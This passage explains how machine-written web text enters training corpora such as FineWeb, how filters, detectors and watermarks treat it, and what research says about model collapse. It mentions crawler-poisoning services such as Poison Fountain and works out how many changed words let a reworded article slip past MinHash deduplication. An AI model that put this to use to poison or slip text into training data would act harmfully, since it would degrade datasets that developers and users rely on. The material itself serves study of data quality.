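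The range applies to sites, but a training corpus consists of text. A plumber's site may have twenty pages, while the 18 sites that share an AdSense account average about 16,000 posts each. If the 23% of sites with advertising averaged ten times as many pages as the others, they would hold three quarters of all pages. He and Govindan don't break down page counts by source of income, so there is no sound basis for estimating a range for text.

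For social media, even a rough range would be a guess. The Weibo study suggests that payment can account for more than half of what people write under a paid scheme, but it doesn't show how much of that text is machine-written. The platform comparisons measure machine-written text but don't show what people would have posted for free. If advertising networks stopped paying, most machine-written websites would probably stay online, but the share of text lost could be much larger than the share of sites lost.

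## How much of it reaches a training corpus?

Commercial developers rarely disclose how much of their training text is machine-written, so outsiders have to estimate it from what crawlers can reach and what filters let through. Articles on open websites that carry advertisements can enter a corpus fairly easily. Whether posts on Facebook or X enter one depends much more on what the platform's owner does with them.

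### Which paid text developers can get

Common Crawl can read most open websites. A site funded by advertising needs visitors from search engines, so its owner has little reason to put articles behind a login. But according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally saves only a randomly selected part of a site, so the site with 16,000 articles about eggs and similar subjects probably contributes only some of them to each snapshot.

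An extreme case shows roughly how much this limits a single site. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", a program that wastes a crawler's time by generating an endless maze of linked pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched the six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026 and found 495 distinct pages from the developer's own maze, though it can generate any number of them. An operator probably gets more articles collected by spreading them over many domains than by putting them all on one site.

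Common Crawl collects much less from the platforms that pay authors directly. Facebook blocks the crawler, most of X requires a login, and Amazon shows only a sample of a Kindle book to people who haven't bought it.

The owners of these platforms can train on posts without using a crawler. X's terms let it do so, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, as it already did elsewhere. The Mississippi man's invented stories could therefore reach a Meta model even though Common Crawl can't read them. Reddit announced agreements in 2024 that give Google and OpenAI access to its posts. Reddit appears to contain less machine-written text than the open web, according to Pangram's data. These terms and announcements show that the companies have access to the posts, but not how much of the text they train on or whether they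 remove machine-written posts first.

Threads can also enter a training corpus through copies on open sites. A popular thread may have dozens of copies on entertainment sites, and a crawler needs to find only one.

Blocking also changes what crawlers can collect. Search Engine Journal reports that about 492,000 sites name Common Crawl's crawler in robots.txt, the file where site owners list what crawlers may visit, and that about 95% of those mentions block it. It also cites a measurement by BuzzStream, a marketing software company, that 75% of top American and British publishers block crawlers that collect training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content. If a third of the English pages in an archive are machine-written and blocking removes a fifth of the human-written ones, the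 machine-written share rises from 33% to 38%, even with no new machine-written pages.

Some blocking may instead keep machine-written text out of training data. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains. New sites are more often machine-written than old ones, so this default could keep crawlers away from many content farms whose owners never chose to block them.

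### One article through FineWeb's filters

Suppose a chatbot writes an 800-word article on whether boiled eggs can be frozen, and the owner of an advertising-funded site publishes it. The steps that Penedo and colleagues used to build FineWeb would treat it roughly as follows:

1. **Blocklist.** The list covers adult sites, so a food site passes.
2. **Text extraction.** The software keeps the article and discards most of the menus and advertisements.
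3. **Language.** Fluent prose easily reaches the required English score of 0.65. Zhang and colleagues found one page of Nepenthes nonsense in FineWeb, and even that had a score of 0.985.
4. **Gibberish and repetition.** These rules look at features such as how many words contain a letter and how much of the text repeats. Ordinary chatbot prose resembles human prose on such measures.
5. **Near-copies.** The article passes unless its wording closely matches another page in the same snapshot. If it does, FineWeb keeps one page from the group at random.
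6. **Leftover web code.** FineWeb drops lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies, and whole pages that contain a curly bracket or the filler text "lorem ipsum". An article about eggs is unlikely to contain any of these.
7. **Layout.** A page fails if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Chatbots often write lists, which can matter here. An article with ten paragraphs and twelve short headings or bullet points has 55% short lines and passes. With 24 short lines it has 71% and fails.

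Near-copy removal is the step most likely to catch mass production, but its success depends on how the producer makes each article. Suppose the owner turns the article into one about duck eggs by changing 20 scattered words. Each change alters five of the overlapping five-word sequences that MinHash, FineWeb's method, compares. The two articles then share 696 of 896 distinct sequences, and the MinHash formula gives an 86% chance that FineWeb treats them as duplicates. With 60 changed words, the chance falls to about 2%. If a chatbot wrote a new article about duck eggs instead, it would probably differ from the original far more.

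None of these steps is designed to detect machine-written text. Penedo and colleagues chose the layout thresholds to catch the kind of junk they had found in the 2013 snapshot, and a chatbot's article usually doesn't resemble that junk.

### How much generated text survives

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines behind three open corpora and ran generated text through them. Some of it was nonsense from Nepenthes, which uses a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the few words before it. Its output has normal vocabulary and punctuation but no meaning. They also tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers fluent text with deliberate errors, mostly in the style of technical documentation. A language model may not have written this text, so it is only a rough stand-in for chatbot prose.

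| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes pages saved by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The 3.0% survival rate matches the released FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of it that came from two 2025 crawls, which had saved 36 Nepenthes pages. At that rate about one page should have survived, and they found one among more than 443 million documents. This is a useful check on the rebuilt pipeline, but nonsense probably survives at a much lower rate than an ordinary chatbot article.

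Poison Fountain's text seems to survive filtering better than ordinary web pages mainly because these corpora keep only English, and just 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. If nearly all the surviving ordinary pages were English, FineWeb kept about 31% of the English pages and C4 about 54%. Compared with those rates, Poison Fountain's text did worse under FineWeb and about equally well under C4. FineWeb removed most of it under a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which removed real documentation even more often. The DCLM-baseline figures are harder to compare, because 0.2% of the 1,904 unfiltered pages is about four pages.

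Trained quality classifiers may favour generated text more than fixed rules do. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM-baseline's classifier on its own, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the unfiltered crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational value, gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14), but this has little practical effect because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3.

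The way developers train these classifiers may explain the preference. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the examples of good text for DCLM's classifier were highly rated posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and machine-written instructions in the OpenHermes 2.5 collection. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the same classifier and adds one trained partly on other synthetic text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from scores that the language model Llama 3 gave to 460,000 web pages. A chatbot's tidy explanation of how to freeze eggs resembles the examples of good text used for at least the DCLM and GneissWeb classifiers.

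A filter that strongly prefers one kind of text can make that text much more common in a corpus. *Gaperon* describes an experiment that mixed questions from standard tests into a large set of web pages. DCLM's classifier ranked every question from two of the tests, MMLU and GSM8K, in the top 5%. If a builder keeps only the top 5% of pages, text that always ranks there becomes about 20 times as common.

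Perplexity filters can favour machine-written text too, if they keep the pages that are easiest for a language model to predict. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb pages. A filter that removes the pages with the lowest and highest perplexity would treat the two sources more evenly.

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models write comments on YouTube videos and compared them with comments people had left on the same videos in 2018 and 2019. They joined short comments into longer documents, then removed documents that were unusually hard to read, had odd spelling or symbols, were unusually predictable or unpredictable, or nearly repeated the meaning of another document. The filters kept the most text from human comments and from comments by several models that each had a particular angle to write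 about. They kept less from a single model without such guidance, a setup probably closer to how a content farm would work.

That result suggests filters for repeated meaning could catch some mass-produced text that MinHash misses. However, Tripto and colleagues set a target length of 200 words for documents built from human comments and 40 for those built from comments with assigned angles, so some of the differences may come from length. FineWeb's published steps don't include a filter for repeated meaning.

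### From a snapshot to a whole corpus

The effect of filtering depends on how often filters keep machine-written pages compared with human-written ones. If S is the machine-written share before filtering and r is the ratio of the two survival rates, the share afterwards is

Sr / (Sr + 1 − S)

In August 2026, S was about 33% for English-only pages with enough text. The figures for Poison Fountain give an r of about 0.4 under FineWeb's rules, which would turn 33% into 17%, and 3.8 for DCLM's classifier alone, which would turn it into 65%. Neither r is a good estimate for the whole web, because Poison Fountain imitates one unusual kind of text and some of the ordinary pages in the comparison were machine-written. But they show that the choice of filter could matter more than the disagreement between studies about the share in Common Crawl.

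Most large corpora combine many years of crawls, which considerably lowers the share of machine-written text. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages imply shares of roughly 5% in mid-2023, 12% in mid-2024, 21% in mid-2025 and 31% in mid-2026. A corpus that took equal amounts of text from every year from 2013 to 2026 would be about 5% machine-written before filtering, ignoring the very small amount from before 2023. A corpus built only from 2026 crawls would have about six times that share. Developers who want models with recent knowledge have a reason to use more of the newest text.

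Filters can also change what share of a corpus's machine-written text exists because of payment. FineWeb-Edu favours pages about education and history, and keeps fewer about business, entertainment and travel. A plumber's service page is therefore less likely to be kept than an advertising-funded article that explains how drains work. The invented courtroom story could pass FineWeb's rules if someone copied it to an open site, but it would probably fail FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

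### Removing machine-written text with detectors

Developers could add a detector to the pipeline. Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% for Open Pangram. At those rates, if 330 of 1,000 English-only pages were machine-written, the detector would remove 238 of them, along with 30 human-written pages. Of the 732 pages left, 92 (13%) would be machine-written. Many developers might accept losing 4.5% of their human-written pages to reduce the machine-written share from 33% to 13%.

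The same detector does more harm on pages that mix English with another language. About 202 of every 1,000 such pages are machine-written, and the false-positive rate is 28.5%. If the sensitivity is again 72%, the detector removes 145 machine-written pages and 227 human-written ones. Because the mistakes cluster on particular domains, a developer could also lose most of a good site.

Removing flagged text would also leave behind the machine-written text that detectors most often miss, which increasingly comes from the newest models. A low flagged share after cleaning would therefore be a poor measure of how much machine-written text remains.

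The computing time and money needed to run a detector on a whole crawl are another obstacle. Open Pangram processed about 30 texts a second for Visokay and colleagues. After filtering, the two crawls that Zhang and colleagues searched have an average of about 220 million documents each in FineWeb. At that speed, checking one of them would take about 2,000 hours on one machine, or nearly three months. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 hours on H100 chips to run the FineWeb-Edu classifier over the entire 15-trillion-token corpus, so a developer with thousands of chips could run Open Pangram. Commercial detectors are more accurate but much more expensive. He and Govindan estimated that checking 15 pages from each of 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000. At that price per page, checking one filtered crawl would cost about $15 million before any discount.

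### Scoring whole collections

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring whole collections of text. Errors on single documents would then partly average out, and a developer wouldn't need to know which model wrote the text. SynthSentry measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases become rarer, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It compares these three numbers, f, with their averages μ in text that is known to be human-written:

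s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here Σ describes how much the three numbers normally vary and how they vary together. A high score means a collection differs from human text by more than the usual variation. A developer would split a suspicious corpus into parts, called shards, and remove the highest-scoring ones until the score of the rest fell below a threshold.

The published tests are too small to show whether this works on real web text. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues mixed human-written sentences with repetitive templates they had written themselves. The score's rank correlation with the true amount of contamination was 0.93, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. Repetitive templates are easy to detect, and a good chatbot may use as wide a vocabulary as a person.

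With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections, the method wrongly flagged 21% of those made of legal, clinical or encyclopedic text. Myakala and colleagues then set the threshold using a separate sample of clean text, which brought the false-alarm rate down to between 4% and 7% across all types of text.

They also tested whether removing suspicious shards helps a model. They hid eight invented facts in a small collection that was 70% machine-written or repetitive text, then trained a small model on what remained after removing different proportions of the shards. The model learned nearly all the facts even when they removed nothing, so removal had almost nothing to improve. When they removed 75% of the shards, they also removed some of the facts, and the model's recall fell.

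The full method took between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens on an ordinary processor, without optimization. Processing a corpus the size of FineWeb would take at least 55 million hours at that rate. Graphics chips would greatly reduce the time, and applying the most computationally demanding measure only to borderline shards cut computation by about 62%.

### Dates, trusted sites and labels

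A date cut-off is easier to apply and more reliable than any detector. Common Crawl records when it saved each page, so a developer who uses only snapshots from before ChatGPT's release can be nearly certain that people wrote the text. However, the developer loses everything people have written since, including all later news and documentation for new software.

Old snapshots can also help sort new ones. If a page in a 2026 crawl has the same text as a copy from 2019, a developer can keep it without running a detector. *Olmo 3* keeps only the newest copy, so a developer following that method would need to store the date of the earliest one separately.

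Using only lists of trusted sites reduces the share of machine-written text but doesn't remove it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages contained machine-written text in August 2026. A corpus limited to the roughly 900 best-connected domains would have about half the overall share of machine-written text, but would lose more than 97% of the eligible pages. Some of those domains are also platforms where anyone can publish. Many of the news sites that would belong on such a list block crawlers, so a developer may have to pay for their text.

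Developers could also remove known networks of sites. For example, the 18 machine-written sites that share an AdSense account have the account number in the code of their pages, so anyone who identifies one site could search for the number and exclude them all. They would have to do this before text extraction, which removes the number.

Watermarks would let people recognise machine-written text without guessing from its style. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model picks slightly more often from one of them. A person who doesn't know the key would pick from that half about 50% of the time, and the probability that they would pick at least 140 of 200 tokens from it is roughly one in 100 million. A developer with the key could therefore remove its own model's output from a crawl with very few mistakes.

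A developer can't detect another company's watermark without that company's key or access to its detector. People who run a model on their own computers can switch the watermark off, and heavy rewriting weakens it. Labels that platforms attach to AI content are easier to lose, because they may disappear when somebody copies the words or a pipeline extracts the main text.

### What developers disclose

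Penedo and colleagues published FineWeb's whole pipeline, so anyone can see that it includes no detector. Companies usually publish far less. Even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, came without their pretraining data.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company removes machine-written pages, gives them less weight or does nothing about them. A useful disclosure would give the dates of the crawls, the detector and its threshold, the share of text removed and the false-positive rate on old pages. Companies could publish these details without releasing the corpus.

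## Does training on it make models collapse?

Model collapse is unlikely to make future models useless as long as developers keep training them on human-written text. In experiments where each model trains only on the previous model's output, quality falls with each generation and rare material tends to disappear first. When the original text stays in the training data, the damage levels off in most experiments. Machine-written text may still stop models from improving as their training sets grow, and some researchers call that collapse too.

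### A bell curve that copies itself

Suppose someone fits a bell curve (a Gaussian) to the measured heights of 100 people. They draw 100 invented heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. Each curve stands for a model, and the heights it was fitted to stand for its training data.

The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance between the n heights and their own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. The next generation starts from the lower figure and loses a little more. After t generations the expected variance is

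(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀²

where σ₀² is the original variance. With 100 heights, each generation loses 1%, and about 37% remains after 100 generations. With 10,000 heights, 99% remains.

In a typical run with 100 heights, only about 13% of the variance remains. This is less than the average across runs, which is pulled up by a few runs in which the spread happened to grow. A common correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run still ends with about 36% of the original variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

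The loss affects rare cases most. In the original population, about one person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean height. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about one in 1.4 million is that far from the mean.

Something similar can happen to subjects in a collection of text. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and a model trained on the collection writes 1,000 new documents, picking each subject at random in proportion to its share of the originals. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents covers the disease, in which case a model trained only on them can't bring it back. If the process is repeated for ten generations, the chance of losing the disease rises to 84%, while a subject that started with 100 of the 1,000 documents is almost certain to survive. Real language models also generalise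 from related material, so they don't lose subjects as mechanically as this.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less. Besides chance in sampling, they name two sources of error. A model may be too simple for its data, like one bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or training may fail to find the best version of the model.

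### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned the pretrained model (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its average perplexity on those articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original.

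In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original text. The researchers describe the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. *Position*, a critique of research on model collapse by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), says that perplexity in this version settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, which fits the first reading. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. Models in this version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping some original text.

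The decline is more obvious in the samples than in the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant text about architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the sequences that were likely under the first model, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced. When the researchers discouraged repetition, perplexity doubled.

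The setup probably encouraged the loss of unusual text. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so their output favoured common wording from the start. The experiment also used a small model and fine-tuning, while the worry about the web mainly concerns pretraining.

A larger study shows how losing rare cases could affect medical reports. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 216,307 radiology reports. They trained each later generation only on reports written by the previous one, starting from the original pretrained model each time. After four generations, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports.

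A shrinking vocabulary is not a reliable warning sign, though. When He and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 eye-clinic notes with an 8-billion-parameter model, the vocabulary more than tripled, largely because the model added irrelevant words. Meanwhile, terms for types of glaucoma became rarer. Producing more machine-written notes didn't prevent the decline, but mixing in real notes and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety.

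### Replacing old data or adding to it

Releasing a new model doesn't remove earlier data from the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacement, where each model's output becomes the whole training set for the next, with accumulation, where that output is added to all the earlier data.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs x. The true rule is y = x·w* plus random noise of variance σ², and a model estimates the weights w* from T examples. The first model's expected error is

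E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The first model then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. Let aᵢ be the error in the weights that the noise in generation i would cause on its own. Under replacement, each model takes over the previous model's weights ŵ and adds a new error:

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ = w* + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up to a total error of nE₁.

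Under accumulation, model n trains on n batches of equal size. Since every batch has the same inputs, its weights are the average of the weights that each batch would give separately. The n − 1 older batches together give ŵₙ₋₁ and the newest gives ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ, so

ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ/n

The new error now has a weight of only 1/n, which becomes 1/n² when squared. The total is E₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64E₁.

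Part of this benefit comes from training on more examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in which each generation discards the old data but makes a new batch as large as the accumulated set. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which rises slowly but without limit. The table gives each error as a multiple of E₁. The last row, included for comparison, assumes that people supply every new batch and that T is much larger than d.

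| Training data | 1 generation | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Replacement with ever larger batches | 1 | 1.5 | 2.28 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulation | 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| New human data every time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

After ten generations, the error is about 1.55 with accumulation and 10 with replacement. The same amount of human data would have reduced the error to about 0.1. In this example the machine-made labels do limited harm, but adding nine batches of them produces a larger error than adding none.

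The same pattern appeared when Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The models predicted the original stories less well with each generation when new synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but as well as before or better when it was added to the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here means only the experiment's starting data.

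Accumulation worked less well in a test with a model that generates faces. The error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, applied accumulation to the bell curve. In generation t it multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²) instead of 1 − 1/n, so the losses quickly become negligible. In the long run, the share of the variance that remains is

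sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 heights per generation, that is about 98%. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. The models again got worse when new data replaced the old, and stayed stable when the data accumulated.

### Training on a fixed-size sample

Accumulating data requires ever larger training sets, which developers may not be able to afford. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested an intermediate case in which all the data remain available, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

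This gave worse results than training on everything and better results than replacement in all five of their settings, which included small language models. The error usually levelled off, although Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had proved that it must. A rough calculation for the bell curve shows why the penalty can be small. If each generation draws 100 heights from everything produced so far, the original heights make up less and less of the sample, but each new batch also changes the pool less. The fitted curve still keeps about 97% of the expected variance.

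A random sample can miss a rare subject that is still in the pool, but a later sample may include it, whereas under replacement a missing subject can never return. This makes an archive of old pages useful even if no single model trains on all of it.

### Why a small share may still matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic result. They consider a single round of training on a mixture in which a share p₂ of the examples has machine-made labels. Those labels follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true ones. In the simplest version of their regression model, with n examples in total and many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

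σ²d/n + p₂²c²

The first part shrinks as the training set grows, but the second doesn't. With enough data, the model learns a weighted average of the right rule and the wrong one, so its predictions are off by p₂ times the difference between them. Collecting more data of the same mixture eventually stops helping.

According to the paper's abstract, a share as small as 1% can have this effect. The formula supports that, but the error at which progress stops may be tiny. At 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of c², the error of a model trained only on unlimited machine-made labels. If σ² and c² are both 1, the two parts of the error become equal when the developer has about 10,000 examples per input. At 31%, roughly the estimated machine-written share of usable English pages in mid-2026, they become equal at about ten examples per input.

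Because the formula squares the machine-written share, mixing in older text can help a great deal. A corpus spread evenly over 2013 to 2026 would be only about 5% machine-written. By this formula, a corpus drawn only from mid-2026 would stop improving at an error about 38 times as high.

Giving machine-made examples less weight reduces the limit but doesn't remove it. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that the best weight for these examples is close to zero when the amount of data is very large. To apply such a weight, someone assembling a web corpus would first have to know which pages were machine-made.

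The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on simple stories mixed with stories that another GPT-2 model had generated. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement. The researchers expected progress to stop eventually but didn't observe this. In another test, which used only generated stories, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond 30 billion. Larger models may therefore learn the faults of machine-written text more thoroughly, although the models tested had at most 204 million parameters.

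### What separates the two results

The results for accumulation and for a fixed share seem to conflict. In the accumulation experiments, 90% of the training set is machine-made after ten generations, and the error stays low. In *Strong Model Collapse*, a share of 1% is enough to stop progress.

One difference between the papers is the kind of error they assume in the machine-made data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each model can represent the true rule and differs from it only through random error, which shrinks as the first model gets more human examples. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a systematic difference from the true rule, which stays the same however much data the developer collects.

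The second assumption fits some paid posting better. Chatbots' occasional mistakes about a date may partly cancel out if they go in different directions, but if thousands of accounts publish invented scandals because scandals earn money, more posts only strengthen the same distortion. For other subjects c² may still be small, since a chatbot's article on freezing eggs, for example, may be quite accurate.

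The two papers also use the word "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a sequence of models avoids collapse if the error stays below some limit. Dohmatob and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if more data no longer improve it. Under the second definition, the regression models trained on accumulating data have collapsed too, because their error never falls below the first model's.

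Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under some, a model collapses if its average error rises catastrophically, rises at all or grows without limit. Others refer to a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, the disappearance of whole types of data, or the appearance of material unlike anything in the original data. One refers to a change in how quickly models improve with more data.

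The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions and not under another. In one experiment with generated faces, an error measure doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment considered this a collapse because the models had got worse, while Gerstgrasser's team considered it evidence against collapse because the error had levelled off.

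Single papers can also blur definitions of collapse. In Shumailov's proof for the bell curve, the distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens because the mean drifts further and further from its starting point, not because rare cases vanish, as a reader might assume. The variance does shrink to zero, but that adds only a limited amount to the distance.

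The researchers forecast that average performance won't collapse but that models will lose some rare material, though how much and how quickly is unclear. They argue that developers use growing amounts of increasingly good data and that old data stay available. Two of the researchers, Schaeffer and Kazdan, also worked on the main papers about accumulation, so the forecast is partly an assessment of their own results.

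Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take in a simple model that only resamples existing items. The number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset, so for the web it would be in the trillions. This is reassuring about total collapse, but rare subjects can disappear much sooner. In the example of the 1,000 documents, the rare disease will probably disappear within two generations, long before the documents all cover one subject.

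### How much fresh human text helps

People keep writing, so new training data usually include some human text. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study this case with a simple language model that estimates the probability of each next token by counting. In generation t, a share αₜ of its nₜ examples comes fresh from people and the rest from the previous model. The expected squared error Rₜ follows

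Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ)R₀ + [(nₜ − 1)/nₜ](1 − αₜ)²Rₜ₋₁

The first part is the chance error from training on a limited number of examples. The second is the error that the model takes over from its predecessor. If the number of examples and the human share stay constant, the error of a large training set settles at about

R₀ / [1 − (1 − α)²]

If a third of the text is machine-written, the error settles about 12% above the first model's. If half is machine-written, the error is 33% higher, and at 90% it is about five times as high. In this model, moderate contamination therefore adds little error, and the error rises steeply only when fresh human text becomes scarce.

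If the training sets keep growing and the human share stays above some fixed minimum, the error eventually falls to zero. That can happen even if the human share falls towards zero, as long as it falls slowly and the training sets grow fast enough. With a share proportional to 1/t, for example, growth proportional to t² is enough. This is much more optimistic than the result for a fixed share of bad labels because here the machine-written text comes from the latest model, so it improves as the models do.

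Without fresh human text, accumulating old data can keep the error limited but can't make later models better than the first. Bakshi and Chakraborty's general argument for this is that text a model generates from its training data contains no information about human language beyond what those data already contained.

They also trained a GPT-2-style model on film plots from Wikipedia. The model collapsed when it was trained only on generated plots. It stayed roughly stable when generated plots were simply added to the earlier data, or when the growing training set included a fixed number of fresh human plots. It improved when fresh human plots made up a constant share of the growing set, although the paper gives that share as a quarter in one place and three quarters in another.

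The formula can also be used to judge detectors. If a developer removes everything that Open Pangram flags, cutting the machine-written share of English-only pages from 33% to 13%, the inherited part of the error falls from 12% to less than 2%. But the filter also removes 27% of the training text, which increases the chance error by 37%. Filtering therefore helps if the crawl contains enough spare text to replace the discarded pages, but otherwise makes the model worse.

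This calculation assumes that machine-written text differs from human text only because of the previous model's mistakes. It leaves out deliberately misleading text, so it understates the value of removing invented stories.

### Many models and one web

A web crawl contains text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw a network with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Human text is a source with no incoming arrows. They define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of human data would have produced.

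A model in this network can avoid collapse without training directly on human text, as long as the data used to train the models it learns from traces back to a stable source. But training on human text doesn't always protect a model. If one model trains only on its own output, and a second trains on both the first model's output and human text, the first gets steadily worse and its errors keep entering the second, so the second collapses too.

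Most large developers start from crawls that contain plenty of human text, so their models train directly on a stable source. A model that trained only on itself could do much damage only if it also supplied a lasting share of other developers' data. The analysis covers regression and related statistical methods, with experiments on small image collections. It doesn't estimate how large that share would have to be for language models.

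Mixing the output of several models might help if each makes different mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, tested this with GPT-2 and found that the share of machine-written text mattered more than the number of models that produced it. When all the training text was machine-written, using five source models instead of one improved perplexity by about two points, which was barely statistically significant. When half was human-written, the number of source models made no difference.

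Wang also describes contamination as an epidemic. Models "infect" collections of text, which then infect new models. Contamination persists if this number is above 1:

√[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

The β terms are the rates at which text collections (D) and models (M) become contaminated. The γ terms are the rates at which developers clean or retrain them, and the μ terms are the rates at which they go out of use. Under Wang's central assumptions, the number is 2.62, and better detection reduces it most. Wang calls the inputs illustrative, and several are little more than guesses. Wang's model also treats each collection as either contaminated or clean, while the other experiments suggest that the amount of contamination matters.

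Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, ask whether feedback can make learning impossible even for a generator with unlimited computing power. In their game, an opponent secretly chooses a language (a set of valid strings) and reveals examples one at a time. The generator wins if, after some point, it produces only new valid strings. In the version with replay, the opponent may also show it the generator's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

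Replay does no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language the opponent might choose. If the number needed can differ between languages, replay can defeat a generator that would otherwise win. A generator that only has to succeed eventually can still do so for any list of possible languages, even an infinite one, but replay can defeat it for some collections too large to list. The task is harder still if the generator must choose a whole language instead of single strings, which is more like releasing a model that anyone can use. Replay can then defeat it even when there are only finitely many possible languages.

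A generator can protect itself by recording its outputs and discounting them when they reappear among its examples. A developer that removes its own watermarked text from a crawl does much the same, though text from other companies' models remains. The game also lets an opponent choose the worst possible sequence of examples, so these results show what can go wrong but not how likely it is on the web.

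### Which assumptions fit the web

Accumulation with a limited sample describes web training data better than replacement does, since developers choose from a growing archive and can decide how much old text to include. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, and FineWeb combines 96 of them. Even if every human-written page went offline tomorrow, developers could still train on copies made before ChatGPT.

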